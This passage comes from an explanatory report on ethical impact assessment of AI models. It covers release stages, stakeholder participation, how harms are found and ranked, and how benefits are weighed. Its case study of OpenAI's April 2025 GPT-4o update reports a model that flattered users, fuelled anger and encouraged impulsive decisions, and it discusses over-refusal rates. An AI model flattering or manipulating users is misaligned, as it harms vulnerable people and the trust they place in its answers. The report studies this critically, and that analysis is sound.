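A team that assesses early can change almost anything but has no model to test. By the time it can see how people use the model, many decisions are difficult or impossible to reverse.

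| Stage | What assessors can examine | What the developer can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Before data collection | Data sources, consent, languages, labour contracts | Almost everything, including whether to build the model |
| During training | The behaviour of unfinished versions | Later training data and fine-tuning; starting again is costly |
| Before release | The finished model and its safeguards | Fine-tuning, filters, documentation, who gets access, and whether to release at all |
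| After release | Real uses, complaints and incidents | For a hosted model, filters, user accounts and the model itself; for open weights, only future versions and advice |

BSR stresses the first stage because training is so expensive that a developer will be reluctant to repeat it to fix a flaw in the data. The developer also has far more influence while it is still negotiating with suppliers. Major updates can make an old assessment obsolete. Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups, advises developers in its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* to revisit their safety checks when they significantly extend a model, for example by adding video to a text-only system.

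A developer's control over a model after release depends on how it provides access. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. If users reach the model through the developer's servers, the developer can watch for misuse, limit the number of requests and cut people off. If users can download the model, misuse is hard to track and they can more easily disable the safeguards.

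A developer that wants to make its model openly available can release it in stages. In 2019, OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months and studied the risks between releases. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days. Solaiman wrote that substantial research into a model's social effects generally takes weeks, months or even years, so the leak left little time for it.

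For open weights, the pre-release assessment is the last chance to make changes that must reach every copy. If the developer later discovers that the model gives out private addresses, it can publish a corrected version, but no one has to install it, and people who want the addresses have a reason to keep the old one. Partnership on AI notes that the developer can't shut down systems that others have built on released weights. It recommends testing before release whether fine-tuning could remove the safeguards, even for specialised open models, which it considers less dangerous.

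After a model is openly released, deployers can still add filters, and hosting companies can refuse to offer it. Open release also lets independent researchers examine the model more thoroughly, so they may find faults the developer missed, although by then the developer can do less about them.

### Who should take part

The developer's staff know the training data and can change the model, but they can't be experts in every field where people will use it. Doctors or fraud investigators, for example, can recognise dangerous mistakes that engineers would overlook. People who may be harmed know how a mistake would affect them. *Reality Check* (2025), a paper on AI evaluation, describes a method from the Alan Turing Institute in which a team identifies the groups most likely to be harmed. The team then decides, in proportion to the risk, how far to involve them, from keeping them informed to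 giving them real power.

Consulting the people affected by a model is difficult when it could affect almost anyone. In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) reviewed methods such as paying people to rate outputs, letting the public vote on a model's principles, and recruiting outside red teamers. Nearly all of them let people advise the developer but gave them no say in its decisions. The researchers call this limit a "participatory ceiling" and attribute it partly to companies' reluctance to share control and partly to the abstract questions raised by a model with no fixed use. A teacher may struggle to say whether respect or clarity matters more in a model's answers, but will probably have firm views on a tutoring program for their own classroom.

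Suresh and colleagues propose involving people at an intermediate level, in a field such as health care or journalism. In one of their hypothetical cases, patient groups pool recordings of different dialects to improve and check a shared system for transcribing medical appointments. Each clinic then decides with its patients whether to use it. The clinics don't all have to repeat the same tests, and patients discuss something they know about. The case studies are imagined, so they can't show whether the proposal works.

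Companies mostly consult people who might buy or use the product. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) surveyed 130 people who work on various kinds of AI, most of them recruited through a paid survey platform. Of these, 58% had involved typical users. Only 11% had involved affected non-users, although 32% said their system affected such people. Similarly, 4% had involved the general public, although 28% said their system affected it. Expecting a system to affect a group made no significant difference to whether developers involved that group.

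Consultation also tended to come late, when people could comment on a prototype but not on its purpose. None of the ten practitioners interviewed had set a system's objectives with the people it would affect. This process leaves out people like job applicants, and EU law does little to change that. The AI Act says only that deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups, as *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) points out.

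There is little direct evidence of what participation adds to an assessment. Kallina and colleagues examined guidance from 29 organisations and found that 22 expected participation to help developers anticipate risks, but they didn't measure whether it had. *Particip-AI* (2024), which asked members of the public to imagine uses of AI and what might go wrong, comes somewhat closer. When considering misuse, participants most often mentioned social and psychological effects (35.3%), then economic ones (32.5%). For systems that worked badly, they most often mentioned economic effects (33.6%), then physical ones (29.8%).

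These answers show that ordinary people can think of a wide range of harms. To find out what affected people add to an assessment, researchers would need to have similar teams assess the same model with and without them, then compare the risks each team found and the changes that followed. None of these studies did so. The main arguments for participation are therefore fairness and the reasonable assumption that people know their own lives.

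### Scoping an imaginary model

Suppose a company plans to release the weights of a chat model with 8 billion parameters. Compressed to four bits per parameter, the weights take up about 4 gigabytes, so the model will run on an ordinary laptop, where neither the developer nor any hosting company can see how it is used.

The assessors begin with the seven base-system categories, because the company can investigate its data, labour and energy use without knowing who the users will be. They then choose three uses, each of which puts a different person at risk: the user, someone the user makes a decision about, and the target of a malicious user.

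| Use | Affected groups | What the developer can test now | What must wait for the deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting job applications | Applicants, especially from stereotyped regions; recruiters; employers | Whether the model prefers one of two equally qualified candidates because of their origin | Which jobs and documents are involved, who reviews rejections, and how applicants can appeal |
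| Answering teenagers' health questions in an app | Teenagers, their families and local clinics | Whether advice on overdoses or eating disorders is safe, and whether it gets worse in some languages | How the app checks age, which emergency services it recommends, and whether a nurse sees alarming messages |
| Writing scam messages | People the scammers target, and the people or banks they impersonate | How convincing the messages are, and how easily fine-tuning removes the model's refusals | Nothing, because a scammer won't carry out an assessment |

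The assessors can check for missing groups using the three levels of impact in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Krishna and colleagues, 2024). The table mostly covers individuals. At the social level, the assessors might add people whom every local employer rejects because the employers all use the same model. At the biospheric level, they would consider communities affected by the model's use of electricity and other resources.

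The company should consult people who know about each use, such as job-seekers' organisations, school nurses and a charity for fraud victims. It should ask them about particular situations while it still has time to change the model.

The questions in the last column go into the model's documentation, preferably with instructions deployers can follow. For hiring, the company might tell deployers to repeat the paired-candidate test with their own job advertisements and to name someone to review rejections.

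The company has to decide how to handle the risk of scams before release, because no responsible deployer will be there to manage that risk afterwards. If the model writes much more convincing scam messages than other free models, the company could retrain it or keep it on company servers, where staff can block abusers. If equally capable models are already free to download, holding this one back would protect few people.

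The company could also offer the model on its own servers for two months before releasing the weights. If users agree to let the company study their conversations, it may find that many want advice on evictions or immigration, which the assessors hadn't considered. The assessors could then add this as a fourth use in the table while the company can still retrain the model or cancel the release.

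## How are harms found and ranked, and which are missed?

The assessors of the imaginary chat model had to think of job applicants, teenagers and fraud victims before they could test anything. Real teams usually build a list of possible harms from published catalogues, invented scenarios, records of past failures and conversations with people who might be affected. Some now also ask a language model for suggestions. The list soon becomes too long to deal with in full, so the team has to rank the harms.

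### Four ways to search

A risk taxonomy is the quickest place to start, because assessors can go down the list and ask how each kind of harm might arise from their model. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues built theirs from 167 papers, which they found by following references and searching a database. They labelled the harms in each paper and grouped the labels into 14 categories. All the papers were in English, none was later than October 2023, and few focused on people becoming too dependent on chatbots. A taxonomy made this way reflects what researchers had chosen to study by a certain date, so it will miss new kinds of harm. Some developers, including KT and LG AI Research, write their own taxonomies.

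Entries such as "unsafe medical advice" are too vague to test, so the team next writes scenarios. It picks a use, a person and a fault, then works out the consequences. Suppose a 15-year-old tells a health app, in slang, that she has taken too many pills. The model doesn't recognise the word and gives her general advice about headaches, so she doesn't call for help. The team can test for this fault by asking the same question in slang and in standard language, and can reduce the risk by having the app give the emergency number whenever a question might be about an overdose. A team that doesn't know how teenagers talk probably won't think of this scenario.

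Incident records depend less on imagination. For *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2024) collected 2,724 articles about 529 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. Teams won't read all of these, so they need a way to find the relevant cases. Farsight looks for reports whose wording resembles the developer's prompt. *RiskLens* (2026) instead ranks past incidents by comparing their technical, operational and user-facing features with those of the new product. For the recruitment chatbot, a case about biased CV-scoring software may matter more than one about a chatbot that swore at customers, even if the second sounds more similar.

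Databases contain only harms that someone noticed and reported. Interviews can uncover others, especially if assessors ask about particular events, such as the last time a person applied for a job and what they did when they heard nothing. But an applicant usually can't tell that a model rejected her because of her home province, so the team needs a test like the paired comparison of candidates to find that harm.

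### Asking a language model for harms

Researchers have built several tools that use language models to suggest harms. AHA! generates short examples of how a system's failures could affect different people. ExploreGen generates possible uses of a technology and sorts them into the EU AI Act's risk categories.

In 2024, Allaham and Diakopoulos tested how good such suggestions were. They started with 91,930 articles about AI from 266 news outlets in 30 countries and kept the 17,590 that mentioned a negative effect. GPT-3.5 summarised the harms in each article and separately described the technology without mentioning any drawbacks. This produced 37,689 pairs of a description and a harm. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 and the small open-weight model Mistral-7B on most of the pairs. They then asked these two models, and GPT-4 and Mistral-7B-Instruct without this fine-tuning, to name one harm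 for each of 514 unused descriptions.

All 514 of GPT-4's answers described negative effects. The researchers rated 99% of them very plausible, but only 21% had enough detail. The fine-tuned models were less reliable. About 15% of GPT-3's answers and 9% of Mistral-7B's did not describe negative effects.

The fine-tuned models covered all ten categories of harm that the researchers had found in the news, but the other two models, GPT-4 and Mistral-7B-Instruct, did not. Both omitted problems with AI-generated content, such as cloned voices. GPT-4 also omitted the safety of autonomous systems, such as self-driving cars, and Mistral-7B-Instruct omitted the governance of AI. Economic effects made up 25% of GPT-4's answers and 33% of Mistral-7B-Instruct's, but only 10% of the harms in the news sample.

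The gaps are less alarming than they sound, partly because GPT-4's two missing categories together made up only about 3% of the news sample. Each model also had just one attempt per description, so the experiment shows which harm it named first, whereas a real team could ask for twenty harms. The news is also an incomplete standard, since Allaham and Diakopoulos point out that their news categories lacked alienation and loss of agency, which appear in academic lists.

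All four models are long out of date, and a current one may miss quite different harms. But a team still can't tell that a whole category is absent just by reading a page of plausible suggestions. To find out, it can sort the suggestions under the headings of a taxonomy and see which are empty.

Asking a second model to check the first may not help much. In *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (2025), three large models rated the harmfulness of smaller models. The large models' ratings agreed with each other but not with those of students or experts. Newer models may do better, and a team can check this by having people rate a sample of the same answers.

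### What templates help people notice

*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes "an abundance" of templates for assessors, but few researchers have tested whether they work. Johnson and Heidari (2023), in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, tested three with 38 students, who played machine learning scientists, product managers and user representatives at a company with a lifelike video chatbot. Half the teams assessed the chatbot as a general-purpose product and half as a tool for first-round job interviews. In one 80-minute class, each team worked through a template from the US government's Chief Information Officers Council, Canada's Treasury Board or Microsoft.

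Afterwards, half the students changed their minds about which value was most urgent for the product. Five of those with Microsoft's template added stereotyping to their top concerns, and no one with another template did. Several with the US template began to worry about children. In both cases, the template had specifically raised the subject. Some students also mentioned, for the first time, people who would never use the chatbot, such as workers who might lose their jobs.

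No comparison group discussed the product without a template for the same length of time, so discussion alone may explain some of the change. But it doesn't easily explain why the new concerns differed by template. The students therefore seem to have learned largely what their template's writers had thought of. Students assessing the general-purpose chatbot also found that parts of the templates didn't fit, particularly in Canada's, which requires a description of the intended use.

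Silva, Moreira and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of AI Ethics Tools in Language Models*, worked with people who had built real models. They found 213 AI ethics tools and discarded those that were purely technical, covered fewer than three ethical principles or couldn't be used on a finished language model, among other reasons. Eight remained, and they had time for four:

- Model Cards is a nine-part form for writing a model card.
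- ALTAI is a European Commission expert group's checklist for trustworthy AI, made up of direct questions.
- FactSheets is a questionnaire with which suppliers describe an AI service to customers.
- Harms Modeling, from Microsoft, has developers rate possible harms as low, moderate or high for severity, scale, probability and frequency.

The researchers held 35 interviews of about an hour each, in which they read out the tools' questions and wrote up the answers. In a pilot, three developers of the CAPIVARA model tried all four tools. The researchers then took the two tools that the pilot group had rated highest and used them with 11 developers of four other Portuguese-language models. Ten of the 11 completed the final survey.

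| Tool | Questions or fields | Interview time in pilot | Pilot rating out of 5 (3 developers) | Main rating out of 5 (10 developers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Cards | 25 | 2 hours | 4.33 | 4.1 |
| FactSheets | 119 | 2 hours | 3.67 | Not used |
| ALTAI | 142 | 3 hours | 2.0 | Not used |
| Harms Modeling | 94 | 4 hours | 4.67 | 3.6 |

None of the ten developers in the main study had assessed the ethics of their model before, so almost any structured discussion was an improvement. Everyone who expressed an opinion agreed that both tools helped identify risks. In the survey, the developers were asked which tool had best addressed each of 24 risks. All ten chose Harms Modeling for toxic language, and nine chose it for stereotypes, for false information and for scams.

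The tools had no questions about slang, accents or regional expressions, which matter a great deal for a model made for one language. In the pilot, two of the three developers said that no tool had addressed a model's failure to represent Brazilian culture. The paper's abstract overstates the finding when it says the tools did not help identify harms specific to Portuguese, because seven of the ten developers in the main study said that one of the two tools had covered this risk.

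Developers differed even more on whether the tools had led them to discuss malicious use. Two of the three pilot developers said none of the four tools had led them to discuss scams, but nine of the ten in the main study said Harms Modeling had. The questions were the same, so what developers discuss when they use a tool must depend heavily on who answers the questions and how the conversation goes.

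Developers of the same model also disagreed about its risks, even though they had attended all the interviews together. The survey covered 24 risks for each of four models, and by a count of the published results, the teams were split on 38 of the 96 judgements. All four teams were split on whether their model failed to represent Brazilians. One pair of developers thought their model had almost none of the 24 risks. If only one team member fills in the form, the result may depend on who it is.

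The study does not establish how many risks the developers found for themselves. The survey gave them a list of risks, and recognising a listed risk is easier than thinking of it. The researchers also kept the completed assessments confidential, so outsiders can't check them.

Eight of the ten developers said the Harms Modeling document revealed the most ethical issues, but eight said they would rather use Model Cards next time. One complained that Harms Modeling had become "an evaluation of the technology rather than the models themselves". Only three said they would definitely use their preferred tool again.

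### How to rank what the search finds

Teams usually rank harms by multiplying each one's likelihood by its severity. Suppose a team tests a health chatbot with 100 questions that teenagers might ask. The chatbot gives the wrong opening hours for a clinic 30 times (harm A) and dangerous advice about an overdose once (harm B). The team gives A a severity of 2 and B a severity of 50. A then scores 0.6 (0.30 × 2) and B scores 0.5 (0.01 × 50), so the wrong opening hours rank above the overdose advice.

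- Harm A: 0.3 × 2 = 0.6
- Harm B: 0.01 × 50 = 0.5

On these scores, the team should correct the opening hours first. If the chatbot had given dangerous advice twice, B would score 0.02 × 50 = 1.0 and rank well ahead. The two scores are equal when B's likelihood is 1.2%. A hundred questions are too few to settle the ranking, because one failure in 100 is compatible with a true rate between about 0.03% and 5.4% (the 95% confidence interval). B's score could therefore be as low as 0.01 or as high as 2.7.

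The severity numbers are even less certain, since no measurement shows that dangerous advice is 25 times as bad as a wasted trip. Many organisations score severity from 1 to 5, so the worst harm can count only five times as much as the mildest. If A scored 1 and B scored 5, A would rank higher, at 0.3 compared with 0.05 for B.

Formulas that combine many answers can hide stranger results. *Ethical Risk Assessment of the Data Harnessing Process of LLM* (Khan and Prithula, 2025) proposes a score for training data based on 23 yes-or-no questions. The score is the sum of four parts: how the developer obtained the data, the data's potential for harm, transparency, and the rights of the people the data describes. Khan and Prithula call the scheme a prototype with ad hoc weights and apply it to two imaginary companies, which score 1.4 and 8.4.

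Applying the formula to the listed answers gives the second company a score of 5.4, which differs from the published total, apparently because that total counts the same 3 points twice. A bigger problem is that the formula gives both companies a harm potential of zero, even though both answer yes when asked whether they will use the data to harm the people it describes. This happens because the formula multiplies that answer by another, which is zero if the company respects people's privacy wishes. An intention to harm these people adds at most 0.045 points, while failing to credit the data's owner adds 0.25.

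No one could spot this from the totals alone. Official templates raise the same concern. Canada's template converts the answers into scores that determine which mitigations a government body must carry out. Several students in Johnson and Heidari's study couldn't understand how it had calculated the scores or what they meant.

Average harm scores can also hide rare but severe failures. A model that is slightly rude in every answer can have the same average score as one that is polite 99 times and then encourages someone to hurt themselves. *SHARP* (2026) argues that the worst failures drive social harm more than average behaviour does, and it gives those failures more statistical weight. Its scores call for caution because they come from three language models acting as judges, and such judges have been found to agree with each other and still differ from people.

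The UN's principles on business and human rights, which UNESCO's questionnaire follows, rank harms by severity instead. Severity depends on remediability, which UNESCO's teams grade, as well as scale (how serious the harm is for the person) and scope (how many people it affects). The overdose advice therefore comes first, however rare it is, because it could kill a teenager, whereas a teenager who goes to a closed clinic can return the next day.

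Ranking harms by severity alone protects victims of rare harms better than multiplying severity by likelihood, and it doesn't depend on a shaky estimate of likelihood. Its weakness is that someone can imagine a fatal outcome for almost any fault in a general-purpose model, even giving the wrong opening hours. A sensible compromise is to deal with plausible irreversible harms first, using likelihood only to order them, and to multiply severity by likelihood for the rest. The team should also publish the range of its estimates so that readers can see which rankings could easily change.

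Scope, the number of people a harm affects, is hard to judge before release, and it can be large even when the percentage of users affected is tiny. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that OpenAI examined a sample of conversations after August 2025 and saw possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people, though the figure doesn't show how many of them ChatGPT had made worse.

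### The flattering update to ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's review of the update. The review was meant to find problems before release, as an ethical impact assessment is, though it wasn't formally one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who worked on a *New York Times* investigation that included interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, add details that the company left out.

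In the last stage of training, OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more high-scoring answers. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like being agreed with, and OpenAI believes that the new score and other changes weakened the main score, which had limited flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

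| Check before release | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tests with fixed questions | Maths, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| Trial by expert staff | How the model felt in use | Some said it felt slightly off |
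| A/B test, in which a small group of users tries the new version | Which answers users preferred and how they used the model | Users liked it and were more likely to return daily |
| Test for sycophancy | Nothing, because the release process had no such test | None |

OpenAI released the model because its numbers were good, despite a few testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call". According to OpenAI, the testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. If the employees are right, the review had identified the harm and OpenAI released the model anyway.

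In either case, the risk was already known. A researcher had described it in 2021, Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022, and OpenAI's own guidelines said its models should avoid it. OpenAI had also seen a related problem in 2020 with Replika, a companion app built on its technology, when distressed users wrote that they needed their chatbots to manage depression. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the reporters that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back had been foreseen.

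In autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use caused their problems, since lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Even so, the finding was a good reason not to treat frequent return visits as a clear sign of success, but OpenAI treated them that way a few months later.

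A better taxonomy would probably not have helped. OpenAI was already researching emotional reliance but had not made that research part of its release process. There was no sycophancy score, so the testers had only an impression to weigh against several favourable measurements.

The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The previous version, released in March, was also too flattering, as chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged when he criticised "the last couple of" updates. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept that version because the company didn't want to lose improvements in maths, science and coding.

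The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. The April update was available for only a few days, so it can't account for all of these cases. News reports also aren't enough to establish how much the chatbot contributed to them.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let some volunteers try new versions early. It also said it would block a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good. It had already said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

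In August 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* reported that the new main model scored 0.052 for sycophancy on fixed conversations, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score to train GPT-5, so the model was in effect trained for this kind of test. Early figures from real conversations are therefore more convincing, although OpenAI measured these too. They show sycophancy falling by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

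GPT-5 launched without an established benchmark for emotional dependence. OpenAI added one in an October update, for which it consulted more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says the update reduced unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65–80%.

Harms that build up slowly are still hard to test for. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who helped compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o, found that GPT-5 was better at recognising mental health problems but could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. A year later, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) argued that most AI evaluations still measured models' task performance and had no systematic way to assess their effects on users.

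## Can an assessment weigh social benefits as well as risks?

The case for releasing a model rests on what people would gain from it, so an ethical impact assessment should include benefits, both when the developer decides whether to release the model and when it decides how tightly to restrict it. An assessor who counts only harms will always find a reason to delay the model or restrict it further, because users can't be harmed by a model that no one can use.

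Suppose the developer of the health chatbot for teenagers considers a filter that blocks every question about drug doses. In 10,000 conversations, the filter would prevent 5 dangerous answers and block 200 useful ones, such as how long to wait between two painkillers. The filter does more good than harm if a dangerous answer is more than 40 times as bad as losing a useful one (200 ÷ 5). This is easy to believe if the answers it prevents could kill someone, but not if they would only be mildly rude.

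Some developers already measure this kind of loss. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), a model card from August, reports how often the model refuses borderline requests that it could safely answer. The rate was 0.84 percentage points higher than for the previous version. The share of text answers that broke Google's safety rules also rose, by 1.17 points, although Google's reviewers judged the failures to be overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. A model can apparently become slightly less helpful and slightly less safe at once, so a developer can't assume that more refusals make a model safer. Refusal rates also don't measure whether the answers benefit anyone.

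### What developers write about benefits

LG AI Research includes a short section on benefits in its reports on the EXAONE models. In *EXAONE 3.0 7.8B Instruction Tuned Language Model* (2024), the company says that open access will help researchers and developers, that the model is particularly strong in Korean, and that people can adapt it for many industries. On LG's own Korean version of a common chatbot test, the model scored 8.92 out of 10, while the best of five rivals of similar size scored 7.92. But LG doesn't show that the model left any Korean speaker better off, for example by helping them finish a task sooner or stop paying for another service.

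The claim about industries is also hard to reconcile with the terms of the release. Outsiders may use the public version only for research and other non-commercial purposes, and LG supplies EXAONE commercially mainly to its affiliates and partners. A small Korean publisher would need a separate agreement to benefit.

Four months later, LG's *EXAONE 3.5* (2024) added a choice of three sizes to the list of benefits, so that researchers could pick a model to suit their computers. LG admits that "precisely identifying specific user needs has been challenging". It responded by reviewing possible uses in many fields and working closely with other LG companies. Those companies can explain what LG's businesses need, but the open release was meant for outside researchers. Both reports are LG's own account, and both mention its ethical impact assessment only in connection with risks, so readers can't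 tell whether anyone assessed the benefits in the same way.

*Gemini* (2023), the report on Google's first Gemini models, describes a more balanced procedure. A team at Google DeepMind wrote impact assessments covering both "societal benefits and harms", and an internal council reviewed them. The benefits included faster summaries, video captions and descriptions of images for people who can't see them. The team then designed tests for harms such as hateful or violent output. Google mentions no equivalent tests for the benefits, although it could have asked blind users whether the descriptions helped them.

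Google's later documents contain less about benefits. The account of the review process in *Gemini 2.5* (2025) mentions "ethics and safety assessments" and test results but not social benefits. Google DeepMind lists coding, video reasoning and business workflows under "Benefit and Intended Usage" in the Gemini 3.7 Flash card, but doesn't say who would gain from these uses or how much. This is only one of 16 Gemini cards with 2026 dates in Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index, so others may be more detailed. In an update on its responsible AI work, Google (2026) promises "economic and societal benefits" from AI as a whole. The update links to projects such as flood forecasting and screening for diabetic eye disease, which are little evidence of the value of any particular chatbot.

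Google weighs benefits against risks most openly for Gemma, its family of open-weight models. In *Gemma* (2024), the company argued that the first models would help science, education and the arts, lower costs for new businesses, and give safety researchers more models to study. It acknowledged the usual dangers of open weights but expected the release to have a "negligible effect" on overall AI risk because larger models were already available. It was confident that the benefits outweighed the risks.

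This argument measures risks and benefits against different baselines. Google counted only the risk that Gemma would add to that of existing models, but it didn't subtract the benefits those models already provided. Test results in its own report suggest that the subtraction would have mattered. On six standard tests, the 7-billion-parameter Gemma averaged 63.8, and Mistral 7B, which was already free to download, averaged 61.0. Most of the difference came from one test of school mathematics. If Mistral's availability means that a scammer gains little from Gemma, the same is true of many students and start-ups. The release could still have been worthwhile, since a small benefit can exceed a negligible risk, but the report doesn't establish that it did.

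Google's reports on its Gemma models have turned the comparison of benefits and risks into a rule, but have not made it more precise. *Gemma 2* (2024) has a section called "Impact assessment", which weighs the benefits of openness against malicious uses such as deepfakes and disinformation. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) states that Google will share models only when it is confident that the benefits "significantly outweigh" the foreseeable risks. Its example of a benefit is ShieldGemma 2, Google's own tool for detecting harmful images. Google also said it had received no reports of malicious use, though people who misuse a downloaded model are unlikely to report it. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) repeats the rule, again without estimating any benefit.

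BSR's human rights assessment starts with people's rights instead of the model's features. For example, BSR says a system that answers questions helpfully can improve access to information, education and science. Describing the benefit this way makes it easier to ask who lacks that access now. A student without any library may gain much more than one with a university library. BSR wants companies to pursue such opportunities as far as they can, but it doesn't let them use the gains to offset harms.

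### Four tests for a benefit claim

Anyone who claims that a model will benefit people should name the group that gains, estimate the size of the gain, compare the model with what those people would otherwise use, and provide evidence. Unless the group is named, no one can check the claim or see whether the people who gain also bear the risks. The comparison is needed because a developer could otherwise take credit for something people already had.

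The best candidate in the EXAONE reports is the smallest EXAONE 3.5 model, with 2.4 billion parameters. LG says academics had asked for models they could train and run on modest graphics cards. At the usual two bytes per parameter, this model's weights take 4.8 gigabytes, compared with 15.6 for the 7.8-billion-parameter version. An 8-gigabyte graphics card can therefore hold the smaller model, but could hold the larger one only in compressed form.

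| Test | What LG reports | Does the claim pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Named group | Academic researchers with limited computing power, who had asked for smaller models | Yes |
| Size | No number of researchers, and no estimate of time or money saved | No |
| Comparison | Scores for four other small models that researchers could download | Partly |
| Evidence | LG's own benchmark results, but nothing on what researchers did with the model | Partly |

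On nine general tests, the EXAONE model averaged 63.3, barely above the 62.1 of Qwen 2.5 3B, a Chinese model of similar size. It scored slightly lower than Qwen on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge in English. Its lead was much larger in Korean. On LogicKor, a Korean test in which another AI model marks the answers out of 10, it scored 8.51, and none of the four rivals scored above 5.29. On this evidence, researchers who work in Korean had much more to gain than researchers in general, so LG could have made a narrower and more convincing claim.

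The licence limits even that benefit. Researchers may modify the model and publish their findings, but they may not use it or its output to develop or improve other models. That rules out a common kind of research, in which one model produces examples for training another.

Before a release, both benefits and risks are forecasts. But the predecessor of *EXAONE 3.5* had been public for four months, so LG could have counted downloads and published papers, then asked a sample of researchers what they would have used instead. Suppose, as an invented example, that 300 groups had used the earlier model and 240 of them said a rival would have done equally well. The benefit to consider would then be what the other 60 gained. Such a survey would cost far less than training a model.

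### Can benefits make up for harms?

People who favour weighing benefits point out that anyone who decides whether to release a model already compares gains with harms, even if they never write the comparison down. Withholding a model can hurt people too. If a company cancels the health chatbot because of a rare error, a teenager who can't reach a clinic may go without good advice, and no incident database will record the loss. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* suggests asking whether a false answer would be worse than no answer. It probably would be for a teenager who could easily phone a nurse, but for one with nobody to ask, that depends on how often the chatbot is wrong and how badly.

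The human rights side relies on the UN's principles on business and human rights, under which good deeds do not "offset a failure to respect human rights". BSR takes this to mean that a company may not use a system's benefits to justify refusing to address its risks. The best argument for this position is that the people who gain and the people who lose are often different. A recruitment chatbot may save employers thousands of hours, but an applicant it rejects because of her home province gets none of that benefit and did not agree to the trade-off.

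This objection is more pressing for general-purpose models. If 100 million people each save an hour a year, the total benefit could seem large enough to justify serious injuries to several hundred others. Each new user would make those injuries seem more justified, even if the new users only wanted help planning holidays and the injuries continued as before.

Who does the weighing also matters. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues describe a company that discovers racial bias in its software for screening job applicants. Policy-makers and civil society may worry about individual rights and social equality, while the company may be more concerned about its reputation and sales. A company that adds up costs and benefits from its own point of view may leave out the main harm, even if its calculations are correct.

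Those who favour weighing can reply that rights conflict with one another, so a rule against offsetting doesn't settle what to do. BSR accepts that rights conflict, and gives the example of a helpful chatbot that improves access to information but may also give instructions that endanger someone's physical safety. There is no official ranking of these rights. BSR's answer is to try to preserve as much of both as possible, a method it calls counterbalancing.

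The filter on drug doses shows how this could work. The developer first asks whether the filter has a legitimate purpose and addresses a precise threat. Preventing overdoses meets both conditions. The developer then asks whether something less restrictive would achieve the same result. If the chatbot could refuse only questions about dangerous amounts and give an emergency number, blocking all 200 useful answers would be unnecessary. The developer must also check that the filter doesn't discriminate, such as by blocking harmless questions more often in one dialect. Where the chatbot has to refuse, it can direct the teenager to a pharmacist, which protects the principle of access to information.

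Counterbalancing still involves weighing, because judging whether a restriction is proportionate means considering both what it prevents and what is lost by imposing it. But it also requires assessors to look for a better option before accepting the harm. If they only totalled benefits and harms, they could approve the chatbot as soon as the benefits were larger, even if an easy repair would have prevented most of the injuries.

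The two sides would therefore agree about many practical cases. For example, both would remove home regions from job applications if this reduced bias with little downside. They disagree when a serious risk remains after the developer has done everything it reasonably can. A strict ban on releasing any model that might contribute to a rights violation would stop almost every release, since BSR itself considers it certain that bad actors will try to exploit generative AI. But if the developer has measured only the risks, "the benefits outweigh the risks" is a poor reason to accept the risk that remains.

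An assessment can respect both arguments by making the decisions in order. The team should first reduce each serious harm as far as it reasonably can, even if the model would benefit other people. It should then compare the remaining harms with the benefits, measuring both against the same existing alternatives and showing the results for each group separately. If the recruitment chatbot still rejects people because of their province, the developer can forbid its use in hiring and release it for other work. If the weights are open, the developer can't enforce that ban, so the comparison has to include applicants rejected by employers who ignore it.

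## What did one developer find when it assessed all its projects?

LG AI Research, which develops the EXAONE models for the South Korean LG group, has assessed the ethics of all its AI projects since 2024 and publishes the results every year. Most other published trials of ethical impact assessment have covered only a handful of systems, so LG's figures are the fullest record of what happens once assessment becomes routine. But LG's own staff made the assessments, checked what happened afterwards and wrote the reports.

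### The five stages

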